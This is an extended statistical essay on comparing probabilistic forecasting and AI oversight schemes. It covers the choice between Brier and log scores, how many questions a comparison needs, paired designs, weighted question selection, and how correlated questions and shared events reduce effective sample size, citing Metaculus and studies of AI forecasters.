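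The Brier score can also favour an overconfident forecast of a rare event. A forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability, so if the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 0 scores better on average than one of 0.3%. The earthquake study gives this as a reason to consider the log score when overconfidence could put lives at risk. It also found that the usual confidence intervals, which assume that the average difference follows a bell curve, were unreliable for Brier scores of such rare events but usable for log scores.

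*The problem with the Brier score* goes further and calls on meteorologists to stop using it. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, instead treat the choice between the two scores as a value judgment about whether 0.01 and 0.001 are quite different probabilities, as the log score treats them, or nearly the same, as Brier does.

Both schemes must answer the same questions, whichever score a researcher uses. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six AI models on resolved prediction-market questions. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, had a Brier score of 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. On matched questions, the later Opus 4.6 scored only 0.009 worse. Comparing one model's score on geopolitics with another's on sports would mostly have measured the difference between subjects. A simple baseline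 also helps in judging a score. On questions that resolved after June 2025, a forecaster who gave every question the overall share of yes outcomes would have scored 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a smaller improvement on that baseline than on the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

### Why accuracy and calibration are not enough

Accuracy counts how often the forecast is on the right side of 50%. On the drug question, both schemes put the probability of approval above 50%, so they are right or wrong together. Even a thousand questions like it would not show through accuracy which scheme is better. Accuracy can also be high without any skill. If 95% of questions resolve yes, a forecaster who always says yes is right 95% of the time. Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

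A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can achieve it without telling one case from another. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is badly calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% forecasts did, but their forecasts are more useful to anyone who wants to know who the next pope will be.

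The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, which is lower when the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The forecaster who says 1% throughout scores 0 for calibration and 0.0099 for refinement. The one with front-runners scores 0.0005 and 0.0080, for a lower, and so better, total of 0.0085. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that every proper score splits in this way. The log score also favours the second forecaster, at 0.032 against 0.056. Calibration can help to explain why a scheme scored badly, but comparing schemes on calibration alone leaves out refinement.

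### Choosing a score in advance

If a wrong judgment has a known cost, the researcher should use that cost as the score. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* gives the example of a windmill owner who sells electricity in advance and pays known amounts for delivering too much or too little.

Supervisors of AI systems will rarely know their losses from wrong decisions so exactly, but they may know the probability threshold at which they would act. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that a proper score adds up the losses from wrong decisions over all such thresholds. Accuracy uses only the 50% threshold, the Brier score weights every threshold equally, and the log score weights a threshold c by 1 ÷ [c(1 − c)], which is largest near 0 and 1. A supervisor who would switch off a system at a 1% risk of serious harm therefore has good reason to use the log score.

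The Brier score is the safer default for questions with probabilities mostly between 10% and 90%. In the worked example, the log score needed 12% fewer questions when one scheme was exactly right, but that saving is too small to justify the risk of one wrongly resolved question deciding the result. The log score is the better choice when many questions have extreme probabilities and somebody has checked the resolutions carefully. Even then, the researcher should clamp both schemes' forecasts to the same limits.

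The researcher should write down the main score, the limits and the test before any question resolves. Trying both scores afterwards and reporting the more favourable one raises the risk of a false alarm above 5%, though not above 10%, because either score could show a difference by chance. Simulating outcomes beforehand can also show whether the planned number of questions could be enough to tell the schemes apart.

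Reporting both scores is still worthwhile because they can favor different schemes, even with unlimited data. If the right probability is 10% and two schemes give 5% and 16%, the 5% forecast has the better expected Brier score and the 16% forecast has the better expected log score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that such conflicts occur over a range of errors.

When the Brier and log scores lead to different conclusions, the score chosen in advance still gives the main result. The researcher should then list the questions on which the schemes' log scores differ most and check how each was resolved, regardless of which scheme it favours. If the disagreement depends on two or three questions, the data can't show which scheme is better at extreme probabilities.

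If a disagreement between the Brier and log scores comes from many questions, the schemes probably have different strengths, and a plot of each scheme's average loss at every threshold will show where those strengths lie. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) describes the clearest outcome, in which one method does better under every score suited to the task. Often no method does. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* compares three models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. One had the best log score, at 0.382 against 0.390 for the other two, but the differences across thresholds were too small for a definite conclusion. If the curves for two oversight schemes cross by more than noise can explain, a supervisor should choose the scheme with the lower loss at the thresholds where they expect to act.

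## How many independent questions a comparison needs

The number of questions needed depends on the size of one scheme's average advantage over the other and on how much the score difference varies from question to question. For the Brier score, both can be derived with a few lines of algebra.

### The score difference on one question

Let a and b be the probabilities given by Schemes A and B. As before, X is the outcome (1 or 0) and p is the right probability. A's Brier score minus B's is

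(a − X)² − (b − X)² = a² − b² − 2X(a − b) = (a − b)(a + b − 2X)

A negative result favours A. For the drug question, the formula gives the same differences as before, −0.07 after an approval and 0.13 after a refusal.

Over many outcomes X averages p, so the expected difference in A's favour is

(a − b)(2p − a − b) = 2(a − b)(p − m)

where m is the midpoint between the two forecasts. If A is exactly right, p equals a and the edge is (a − b)², the square of the disagreement.

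The scatter comes from X alone, which the formula multiplies by −2(a − b). Multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of p(1 − p), so the variance of the score difference is

4p(1 − p)(a − b)²

MacKay derives the same variance. Since 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1, the standard deviation on a question is never more than the disagreement between the two forecasts. A researcher can therefore bound this noise from the forecasts alone, before any question resolves. With 100 questions and a typical disagreement of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the average difference is at most 0.10 ÷ √100 = 0.01, and MacKay treats a gap of two standard errors, 0.02, as convincing. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament against a colleague who had been copying the bookmakers, but the margin was 0.002,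 well short of that threshold.

### From one question to a sample size

Let n be the number of independent questions, σ the standard deviation of the score difference on one question, and δ the edge. The average difference over n questions has a standard error of σ ÷ √n.

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the average lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because a bell curve has 5% of its area beyond that distance. If the edge is really δ, the averages scatter around δ instead of zero. For 80% of them to clear the cut-off, the cut-off has to sit 0.84 standard errors below δ. The edge must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

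δ = 2.80σ ÷ √n, and so n = (2.80σ ÷ δ)² = 7.85σ² ÷ δ²

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for tests of language models in general. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires about a third more questions.

Now suppose A is right on every question and B is always off by the same amount, d. Then σ² is 4p(1 − p)d² and δ is d², which gives

n = 7.85 × 4p(1 − p) ÷ d²

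| Disagreement (percentage points) | Edge | Questions needed if p = 0.5 | Questions needed if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0025 | 3,140 | 1,130 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 785 | 283 |
| 15 | 0.0225 | 349 | 126 |
| 20 | 0.0400 | 196 | 71 |

Halving the disagreement between two schemes quadruples the number of questions needed. Sensible schemes will seldom be 15 points apart on something that is 90% likely, so the last column is less encouraging than it looks.

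A researcher can also use the formula to work out what a fixed number of questions can detect. With 100 questions near 50%, the chance of detecting a scheme that is 10 points off is 17%. The scheme would have to be 28 points off for that chance to reach 80%.

These figures assume a single test after every question has resolved. Because forecasting questions resolve one at a time, researchers may be tempted to check the running total and stop once it becomes significant, which raises the false-alarm rate. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, addresses the same problem on public leaderboards by replacing 1.96 with a stricter cut-off that allows for continual checking but requires more questions.

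### When neither scheme is right

In practice no scheme will be right on every question. Putting the general edge and variance into the sample-size formula gives

n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) ÷ (p − m)²

When all the questions share the same forecasts, the size of the disagreement cancels out, and what matters is how far the right probability, p, lies from the midpoint between the two forecasts. Suppose p is 0.5 and the forecasts differ by 10 points. If A is exactly right, p is 5 points from the midpoint and the comparison needs 785 questions. If p lies between the forecasts, 2 points from A and 8 from B, the comparison needs about 2,180. If A and B are off in the same direction, A by 2 points and B by 12, it needs only about 400.

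Over a varied set of questions, each scheme's forecasts are too high on some and too low on others. Suppose A is typically off by 10 points and B by about 14, with mean squared errors of 0.01 and 0.02. The edge is 0.01, the same as in the table's second row. But if the two schemes' errors are independent, the mean squared disagreement is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, three times as large as in that row, so the comparison needs about 2,360 questions instead of 785.

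A comparison needs fewer questions when the two schemes' errors are positively correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, perhaps because the same person makes both forecasts from the same news, the mean squared disagreement falls to 0.016. The edge stays at 0.01, so about 1,250 questions are enough.

### An estimate for AI forecasters

*Foresight Arena* uses a power analysis to estimate how many questions are needed to detect an AI agent's edge over the market price: about 350 for an edge of 0.02, 1,400 for 0.01 and 5,600 for 0.005. The benchmark's planned 50 rounds of seven questions would total 350, about the number needed for an edge of 0.02.

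The analysis assumes that the questions are independent, that the correct probability is always 0.5, and that the disagreement is 15 points whatever the edge. It also uses a one-sided test, which can detect an advantage in only one direction and has a cut-off of 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. That is suitable for testing whether an agent beats the market, but someone comparing two oversight schemes usually wants to know which is better. This requires a two-sided test, which raises the first two figures to about 440 and 1,770.

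The fixed disagreement is a bigger problem, because edge and disagreement are not independent. For an edge of 0.02 with a 15-point disagreement on every question, the better forecaster has to be within a point of the right probability. The same analysis lists an edge of 0.10 as detectable with 14 questions. If the right probability is 0.5 and the forecasts are 15 points apart, an edge that large requires forecasts of about 24% and 9%, both badly wrong in the same direction. If one forecaster were right, an edge of 0.10 would require a 32-point disagreement, and the same one-sided test would need 62 questions.

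For small edges, by contrast, the assumption overstates the number of questions needed. In the paper's simulation of about 350 questions, the best agent had an edge of 0.0049 with a standard error of 0.0036. This implies a standard deviation of 0.067 per question, less than half of the 0.15 used in the power analysis. With the smaller standard deviation, detecting the agent's edge would take about 1,200 questions, whereas the published formula gives about 5,800.

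The common rule that halving the edge quadruples the number of questions needed holds only if the disagreement stays the same. If A is right and B moves closer to it, the disagreement shrinks along with the edge, so halving the edge only doubles the number needed.

The analysis also omits the variance that comes from sampling questions. The edge differs between questions, so if the questions are a sample from a larger population, a different sample would have had a different average edge. Miller accounts for this with the law of total variance, by which the full variance is the average variance due to outcomes plus the variance of the edge across questions.

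When one scheme is right throughout, the variation in edge between questions hardly matters. If every event has a 50% chance, A always gives 50%, and B agrees with A on half the questions but is 20 points off on the other half, this variation adds 2% to the number of questions needed. It matters more when each scheme is right some of the time. Suppose every event has a 90% chance, and on each question one scheme gives 90% and the other gives 50%. If A is right on 60% of the questions and B on the other 40%, A's average edge is 0.032. Outcome variance alone implies about 440 questions, and the variation in edge raises that to 630.

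Oversight comparisons should include the extra term because a supervisor will use the scheme on new questions. A researcher could leave it out if they only wanted to know which scheme was better on these particular questions. Nobody has to estimate the term separately, because the ordinary sample variance of the score differences in a pilot study already includes it, along with any run-to-run noise in an AI model's answers.

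### What pairing saves

All of this assumes that both schemes answer the same questions. Suppose instead that each gets its own random draw from the same pool, that each scheme's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the edge is 0.01. The two variances now add, so the number of questions for each scheme is

7.85 × (0.25² + 0.25²) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 9,800

That makes 19,600 questions in all. If both schemes answer the same questions, and A's probabilities are right while B's are always 10 percentage points off, MacKay's limit means that 785 questions are enough.

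The saving arises because most of the luck on a shared question cancels, along with the unavoidable uncertainty that makes the question difficult. For example, an unexpected refusal hurts a forecast of 0.70 and a forecast of 0.60 alike. Subtracting one luck term from the other leaves 2(b − a)(X − p), which is small when the forecasts a and b are close.

A standard deviation of 0.25 is fairly cautious. It is the highest possible for a scheme that always gives the right probability, and it occurs when the probability for every question is near 85% or 15%. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.17 for three AI models, which would lower the unpaired requirement to between 3,600 and 4,800 questions per scheme. The confidence intervals in Li and colleagues' study of prediction-market questions imply a standard deviation of about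 0.2, which would require about 6,300 questions.

In the same study's real forecasts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on 1,501 shared questions, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.017. If the two models had answered separate sets of that size, the interval would have run from roughly −0.006 to 0.024, and the result would have been inconclusive. Each model would have needed more than three times as many questions to match the precision of the paired comparison.

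Even so, the paired study had fewer questions than a planner would have wanted. A new study would need about 2,400 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.009 with that much noise. Kotawala points out that this shortfall is common among results that only just reach significance. A difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors comes from a test with about half the questions needed for 80% power.

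The number of questions that pairing saves depends on the correlation ρ between the two schemes' scores. If both sets of scores have the same standard deviation s, the variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − ρ), so pairing multiplies the required number of questions by 1 − ρ. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.75 among four Claude models on recent questions, which would cut the number to a quarter. The average between Claude and Qwen models was 0.53, which would cut it roughly in half. Kotawala found that unpaired comparisons typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as paired ones, across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard that counts right and wrong answers. Pairing should give one of the larger reductions in this range when two oversight schemes rely on the same people or the same model, though only a pilot study can confirm this.

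The factor of 2 in that variance is easy to leave out. Many calculators return a sample size based on one scheme's variance, and users then multiply it by 1 − ρ. In Kotawala's example, two models are right 65% and 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.30. The comparison needs 1,028 questions, but this shortcut gives 515 with three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked.

### Two checks against simulations

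Metaculus simulated a perfect forecaster and several noisy ones without using the formulas, so its results can help check them. It added noise to the log odds of each correct probability, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), and compared the forecasters' log scores with a paired test. It concluded that even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the result would be significant less than half the time.

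The noisiest forecaster had an average log score of 0.581 and the perfect one 0.501, so the edge was 0.08. On each question, the difference between their log scores has two possible values, one for yes and one for no, and these are exactly as far apart as the noise shifts the forecast's log odds. With noise of standard deviation 1, the variance due to the outcome averages p(1 − p), which is 1/6 for probabilities spread evenly. Variation in the edge across questions adds about 0.02, which brings the standard deviation to 0.43 per question. Over 100 questions, the edge is 1.9 standard errors, which gives a power of about 46%. For a forecaster half as noisy, who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, the power is about 17%.

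The theory also predicts how often the worse forecaster wins a 50-question contest outright. It gives 24% for the forecaster half as noisy, the same as the simulation, and 9% for the noisiest, compared with 8% in the simulation.

One reader of the Metaculus post asked whether it matters which forecaster is better if 100 questions aren't enough to tell them apart. The author replied that a forecaster who is consistently off by 10 points is meaningfully worse. The reply seems right for oversight. A supervisor may apply a scheme to thousands of judgments, so a difference too small to detect in a tournament can still lead to many bad decisions.

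Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues (2020) found similar numbers by simulating a football forecasting contest. For *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup*, they ran an online contest in which 57 entrants gave probabilities for all 64 matches. They then treated the winning entrant's probabilities as the truth and simulated the tournament 100,000 times. That entrant came first in only 28% of the simulations, despite having the correct probability for every match. When they lengthened the tournament by drawing repeatedly from the same matches, the entrant needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of winning. The third-placed entrant needed about 1,024 when their probabilities were treated as the truth instead.

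These figures are not directly comparable with the table, because a football match has three outcomes, the perfect forecaster had to beat 56 rivals instead of one, and coming first does not require a significant lead. As a rough comparison, when two schemes forecast yes-or-no questions with p = 0.5, a perfect scheme has a 95% chance of scoring better than its rival if its edge is 1.645 standard errors. It has that edge with 576 questions if the rival's forecasts are off by about 7 percentage points, and with 1,024 if they are off by about 5. Those are plausible gaps between good football forecasters. Showing a significant difference from the same rivals with 80% power would take about three times as many questions.

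### Choosing questions on which the schemes disagree

If two schemes give the same probability for a question, they get the same score whatever happens, so the question doesn't help compare them. Suppose the right probability is 0.5 for every question and scheme A always gives it, while scheme B agrees with A on 80% of questions and is off by 20 percentage points on the rest. A researcher who picks questions at random needs about 1,000 to detect that A is better. The schemes disagree on only about 200 of those, so a researcher who resolves only the questions where they disagree needs about 200.

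However, the two researchers will report different edges. The first will find an edge of about 0.008 over all questions, and the second will find an edge of about 0.04 over the questions where the schemes disagree. The discarded questions contribute exactly zero here, so multiplying 0.04 by the 20% share of disagreements gives 0.008.

Discarding small disagreements is riskier, because it can reverse the result. Suppose A is right on a tenth of the questions, where the schemes are 30 points apart, and B is right on the other nine tenths, where they are 12 points apart. Averaged over all questions, B is better by 0.9 × 0.0144 − 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.004. A researcher who keeps only the large disagreements will find A better by 0.09. That may be a useful finding about large disagreements, but it picks the wrong scheme for general use.

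*Foresight Arena* proposes scoring agents only where they meaningfully disagree with the market, because it says bold forecasts shrink the standard error. Under its own variance formula, however, they increase it. Selecting large disagreements can still help because, when either the agent or the market is right, the edge grows with the square of the disagreement, while the noise grows only in proportion to it. But the result should be labeled as an edge on contested questions.

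A better method is to favour questions on which the forecasts disagree, without excluding the rest. In *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer work out how to draw test items to give a comparison the most statistical power. For Brier scores, the chance of drawing a question should be roughly proportional to the disagreement, with less emphasis on questions near certainty. The analysis then weights each drawn question in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the weighted average still estimates the edge across the whole pool.

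Suppose p is 0.5, A always forecasts it correctly, and B is off by 2 points on 80% of the pool and by 20 points on the rest. Under weighted drawing, each large disagreement is ten times as likely to be drawn as a small one and counts a tenth as much. Detecting A's advantage takes about 940 questions with random drawing and about 360 with weighted drawing. The reduction depends on how unequal the disagreements are, and there would be none if they were all the same size.

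In experiments on spam filtering, object recognition and two numerical prediction tasks, Sawade and colleagues needed between 60% and over 90% fewer labels than with random sampling. When they randomly swapped the two models' predictions so that neither model was better, false alarms did not increase.

The weights are necessary because, as *Active Testing* (2021) warns, choosing test items with the help of a model's own predictions biases the result, and this bias harms testing far more than training. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines such weights with another model's predictions of the missing answers. This reduces noise without adding bias, and gives confidence intervals that are valid in large samples.

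All these methods were built for cases where predictions are easier to get than true answers. The reverse is often true of forecasting questions. Looking up an outcome takes minutes, and waiting for 1,000 questions to resolve takes no longer than waiting for 100 with the same deadlines. If people make the forecasts, their time is most of what a comparison requires, and the researcher does not know where two schemes disagree until the forecasts under both are collected.

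To get around this, a researcher could predict where the answers will differ by having a cheap AI model answer a large pool of questions both holistically and in parts, then give people mainly the questions on which the model's two answers differ most. Poor predictions would only mean that people have to answer more questions, because Sawade and colleagues show that the weighted estimate approaches the right value under any selection rule that leaves every question some chance of being drawn.

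## How correlated questions shrink the sample

The sample sizes so far assume that questions are independent, but questions in real sets seldom are. In 2024, Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with the clade I variant of mpox before January 2025. It expected the answers to be correlated, because either the virus would spread and many countries would report cases, or it would stay contained and most would report none. The set would provide as much information about skill as 15 independent questions if the outcomes were unrelated, but no more than a single question if they were certain to match.

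To find where a group lies between those extremes, let σ² be the variance of the score difference on each of its m questions. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of these differences, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of their sum is the m separate variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

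(σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Kish. Dividing m by the design effect gives the effective number of questions. The 15 mpox questions count as 6.25 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and as 2.3 if it is 0.4. The effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, however large the group is.

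Even a small correlation within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway the judgments of language models, has 8,387 observations of only 63 items, or about 133 per item. The correlation within an item is just 0.066, but it reduces the effective number of observations to about 870. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes test prompts written in families of 25 from the same template. A correlation of 0.1 within families reduces the effective sample to 29% of the nominal one.

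### Which correlation matters

Two schemes can answer highly correlated questions and still produce score differences that are nearly unrelated. On question i, let dᵢ be A's forecast minus B's. The Brier difference contains the outcome only in the term −2dᵢXᵢ, so once both forecasts are fixed, the covariance between the score differences on questions i and j is

4 × dᵢ × dⱼ × (covariance of Xᵢ and Xⱼ)

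The correlation between the two score differences therefore has the same magnitude as the correlation between the two outcomes, but its sign depends on the forecasts. If the outcomes are positively correlated, it is positive when A is above B on both questions or below B on both, and negative when A is above B on one and below B on the other.

Suppose each of the 15 countries has a 30% chance of confirming a case, the outcomes have a correlation of 0.4, and A always forecasts 30%. B's forecast is always ten percentage points too high or too low, so A's edge is 0.01 on every question.

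| B's forecasts | Design effect | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for all 15 countries | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 40% for 12 countries, 20% for 3 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 40% for 8 countries, 20% for 7 | 0.63 | 24 |

In the last row, a wide outbreak improves B's scores on eight countries and worsens them on seven. Most of the shared luck cancels, so the 15 correlated questions provide more information than 15 independent ones would.

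Counting on that would be unwise. The AI models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved yes. A scheme that corrected this overestimation would give lower probabilities than an uncorrected one on most questions, as in the table's first row.

Score differences can also move together because a scheme repeats the same mistake throughout a group of questions. If B's forecasts rest on a wrong view of how mpox spreads, they may score badly for all 15 countries, even if the countries' outcomes are independent. Miller's sample-size formula for grouped questions has separate terms for expected scores that vary together and for shared luck. Forecasts that are too high for some countries and too low for others don't cancel out in the expected scores, because the penalty depends on the square of the error.

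### Metaculus's question weights

Metaculus proposed a simple correction for its contests between AI bots and people. An independent question gets a weight of 1, and each question in a group of N logically related ones gets a weight of

log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

A question asked for the second time has a weight of 1/2, for the third time 1/3, and so on. The organisers used their judgment to weight questions that were merely similar, such as the popularity of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on two dates. About 40% of the questions had a weight of 1 and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so 100 questions counted as roughly 70.

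The weights go into a t-test, a significance test that allows for error in estimating the noise from a limited sample. Its standard error is the weighted standard deviation divided by the square root of the total weight. The total weight also replaces the number of questions when looking up the significance cut-off.

If the weights match the real correlations, this standard error is correct. Suppose a group has N questions, each with variance σ² and weight w, where w is 1 divided by the group's design effect. The group then adds w² × Nσ² ÷ w, or wNσ², to the variance of the weighted sum. The total across groups is σ²W, where W is the total weight of all the questions. Dividing by W² gives the variance of the weighted average, σ² ÷ W, which is what the test assumes.

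So the method depends on whether the formula implies sensible correlations. The last column below shows the implied correlation, ρ, which we get by setting the design effect equal to 1 ÷ w and solving.

| Questions in group | Weight of each | Weight of the group | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |
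| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 |

The formula treats two related questions as near-duplicates but questions in a large group as only loosely correlated. There is no reason for mpox questions about 15 countries to be less correlated with one another than questions about three.

Many of Metaculus's groups consist of questions about whether the same figure will exceed different thresholds, and the correct design effect for such a group can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose the N thresholds divide the possible results into N + 1 equally likely ranges, and one scheme's forecasts are higher than the other's by the same amount at every threshold. The number of thresholds exceeded is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to N, so its variance is N(N + 2) ÷ 12. The variances of the separate outcomes add up to N(N + 2) ÷ [6(N + 1)]. Dividing the first by the second gives a design effect of (N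 + 1) ÷ 2, so the group counts as 2N ÷ (N + 1) independent questions.

By this calculation, three thresholds are worth 1.5 independent questions, the same as Metaculus's figure. Six thresholds, the size of the largest group in the 2024 contest, are worth 1.7, compared with Metaculus's 2.4, and 15 are worth 1.9, compared with 3.75. A group is always worth less than two independent questions, however many thresholds it has. Metaculus's formula is therefore reasonable for small groups of this kind but gives large ones too much weight.

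The weighting formula can be much too strict for mutually exclusive outcomes. Metaculus gives the example of 64 questions about which team will win a college basketball championship, which together get a weight of about six. One team's victory rules out the other 63, and a scheme whose probabilities add up to 100% can't favour every team at once. If the teams have equal chances, the design effect is 64 ÷ 63, close to the value of 1 for independent questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes a forecasting benchmark called Prophet Arena, groups yes-or-no questions by event and notes that only some are mutually exclusive. A weighting formula would have to make the same distinction.

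Wrong weights can produce many false positives. A study might consist of many groups like the mpox set, with a correlation of 0.4 and disagreements that always point the same way within a group. If the schemes are equally good, a test that ignores the grouping will report a difference about 45% of the time instead of 5%. Using Metaculus's weights reduces this to about 13%, which is still more than twice the rate the researcher meant to accept.

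Metaculus acknowledges that its method doesn't capture the full covariance between questions. Fixed weights can't capture it, because it depends on how the two schemes disagree. The same group of questions may need a low weight for one pair of schemes and a high weight for another. By 2025, Metaculus was weighting only some of the questions put to bots, and it gave every question in its comparison with professional forecasters a weight of 1.

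### Measuring the correlation from the scores

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for testing language models. The researcher has to specify which questions belong together but doesn't have to guess how correlated they are. The researcher subtracts the overall average score difference from each question's score difference, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total, and adds the squares. Dividing the square root of that sum by the number of questions gives the standard error.

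Squaring each group's total accounts for correlation within the group, whether positive or negative. Suppose a group has three questions whose score differences are all 0.05 above the average. As a group, they contribute 0.15² = 0.0225 to the sum of squares, three times the 3 × 0.05² = 0.0075 they would contribute if treated as independent. If one of them were 0.05 below the average instead, the group would contribute only 0.05² = 0.0025.

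Miller computed standard errors for single models on three tests, with and without clustering. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the unclustered one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Since the required number of questions grows with the square of the standard error, DROP's 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio for score differences between two schemes may be higher or lower, and a pilot study can estimate it if it samples whole groups.

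An alternative is to estimate one common correlation for all groups, but this is less flexible than the clustered formula. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that when some groups are highly redundant and others are not, the single estimate is an average across them, whereas the clustered formula measures the variance directly.

A researcher can also use the bootstrap, which resamples the data. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, draws whole groups at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results shows how much the comparison depends on which groups were sampled. *Foresight Arena* suggests using either this method or clustered standard errors for rounds that contain several markets on one election.

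Metaculus's bootstrap instead draws individual questions with probability proportional to their weights, and the number of draws equals the total weight. This breaks up the groups, so the bootstrap accounts for correlation only through the weights. Metaculus found it reassuring that the bootstrap closely agreed with its t-test, but both use the same weights, so their agreement can't show that the weights are right.

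The clustered methods, however, need many groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a nominal 5% test gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that clustered standard errors also give unreliable intervals on small tests, and recommends a Bayesian method that models the groups explicitly.

It is hard to decide how broadly to define a group. Bosse and colleagues' 1,499 questions fall into 12 topics, which is too few for clustered standard errors to work well. Grouping by event would give many more groups but would ignore any correlation between, say, two events in the Gaza war. I would group by event for the main analysis, then check whether the conclusion changes when each topic is left out in turn.

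### Events that touch nearly every question

Grouping questions assumes that the groups are independent, but some events affect them all. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that is asked in September 2024 to forecast American politics and economics for 2025, including whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. The presidential election two months later affects many of the answers, whatever their topic. The COVID-19 pandemic affected an even wider range of questions.

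*Demand Under a Mechanical Price* (2026), a study of fees on the Ethereum blockchain, has the same problem because its evidence comes from one software upgrade on one date. Clustered standard errors account for noise between its groups, but not for the risk that something else affected all of them that day. The study therefore repeats its analysis on dates with no upgrade to see how large an effect appears by chance.

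Even a tiny correlation across the whole set puts a ceiling on what it can show. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which concerns people's ratings of AI answers, rearranges the design effect to find how many correlated observations match n₀ independent ones:

n = n₀(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − n₀ρ)

Comparing two schemes ten points apart takes 785 questions if the questions are independent. If the score differences on every pair of questions have a correlation of 0.001, it takes about 3,650. If the correlation is 1/785 (about 0.0013) or higher, no number of questions is enough.

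The ceiling is less severe if the shared event would help one scheme on some questions and the other scheme on others. If a Republican victory would help A on half the questions and B on the other half, most of the shared luck cancels. The problem is worst when the same outcome would help one scheme on most of the questions.

### How a bet on one event can win

Suppose a policy has an 80% chance of being adopted if the Republican wins and a 30% chance if the Democrat wins, and each candidate is equally likely to win. The right forecast is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55. A scheme that assumes the Republican will win gives 0.80 instead, and it makes the same assumption on every question the election affects. An oversight scheme could easily do this by accident if it splits a question into parts and passes on only the most likely answer to each part.

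Paleka and colleagues give a simple example with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether the visible coins each have a 2/3 chance of landing heads or each have a 1/3 chance. One forecaster always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and a third says 1/2, the right probability for anyone who can't see the hidden coin. When the visible coins favour heads, the first forecaster averages a log score of 0.64, where lower is better, the third 0.69 and the second 0.87. When they favour tails, the first and second swap scores. With enough flips, the forecaster with the right probabilities almost never has the best score.

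More flips don't help because the hidden coin gives any two visible flips a correlation of 1/9. By the design effect, any number of flips then counts as at most nine independent questions, but showing that 1/2 is a better forecast than 2/3 takes about 280 at 80% power with the Brier score.

Contestants have reasons to make such bets deliberately. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions that asked for a number. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when answering honestly, 16.2% when distorting one answer, and 17.3% when distorting two. The incentive to distort a single answer became much weaker after about ten questions. But when one hidden event drives all the answers, adding questions about it doesn't weaken the incentive.

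Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current AI forecasters bet in this way, since their answers are not very consistent with one another. But it can also happen unintentionally. If a researcher tests many schemes over one period and keeps the best, the winner may be the one whose forecasts happened to be based on the right election result.

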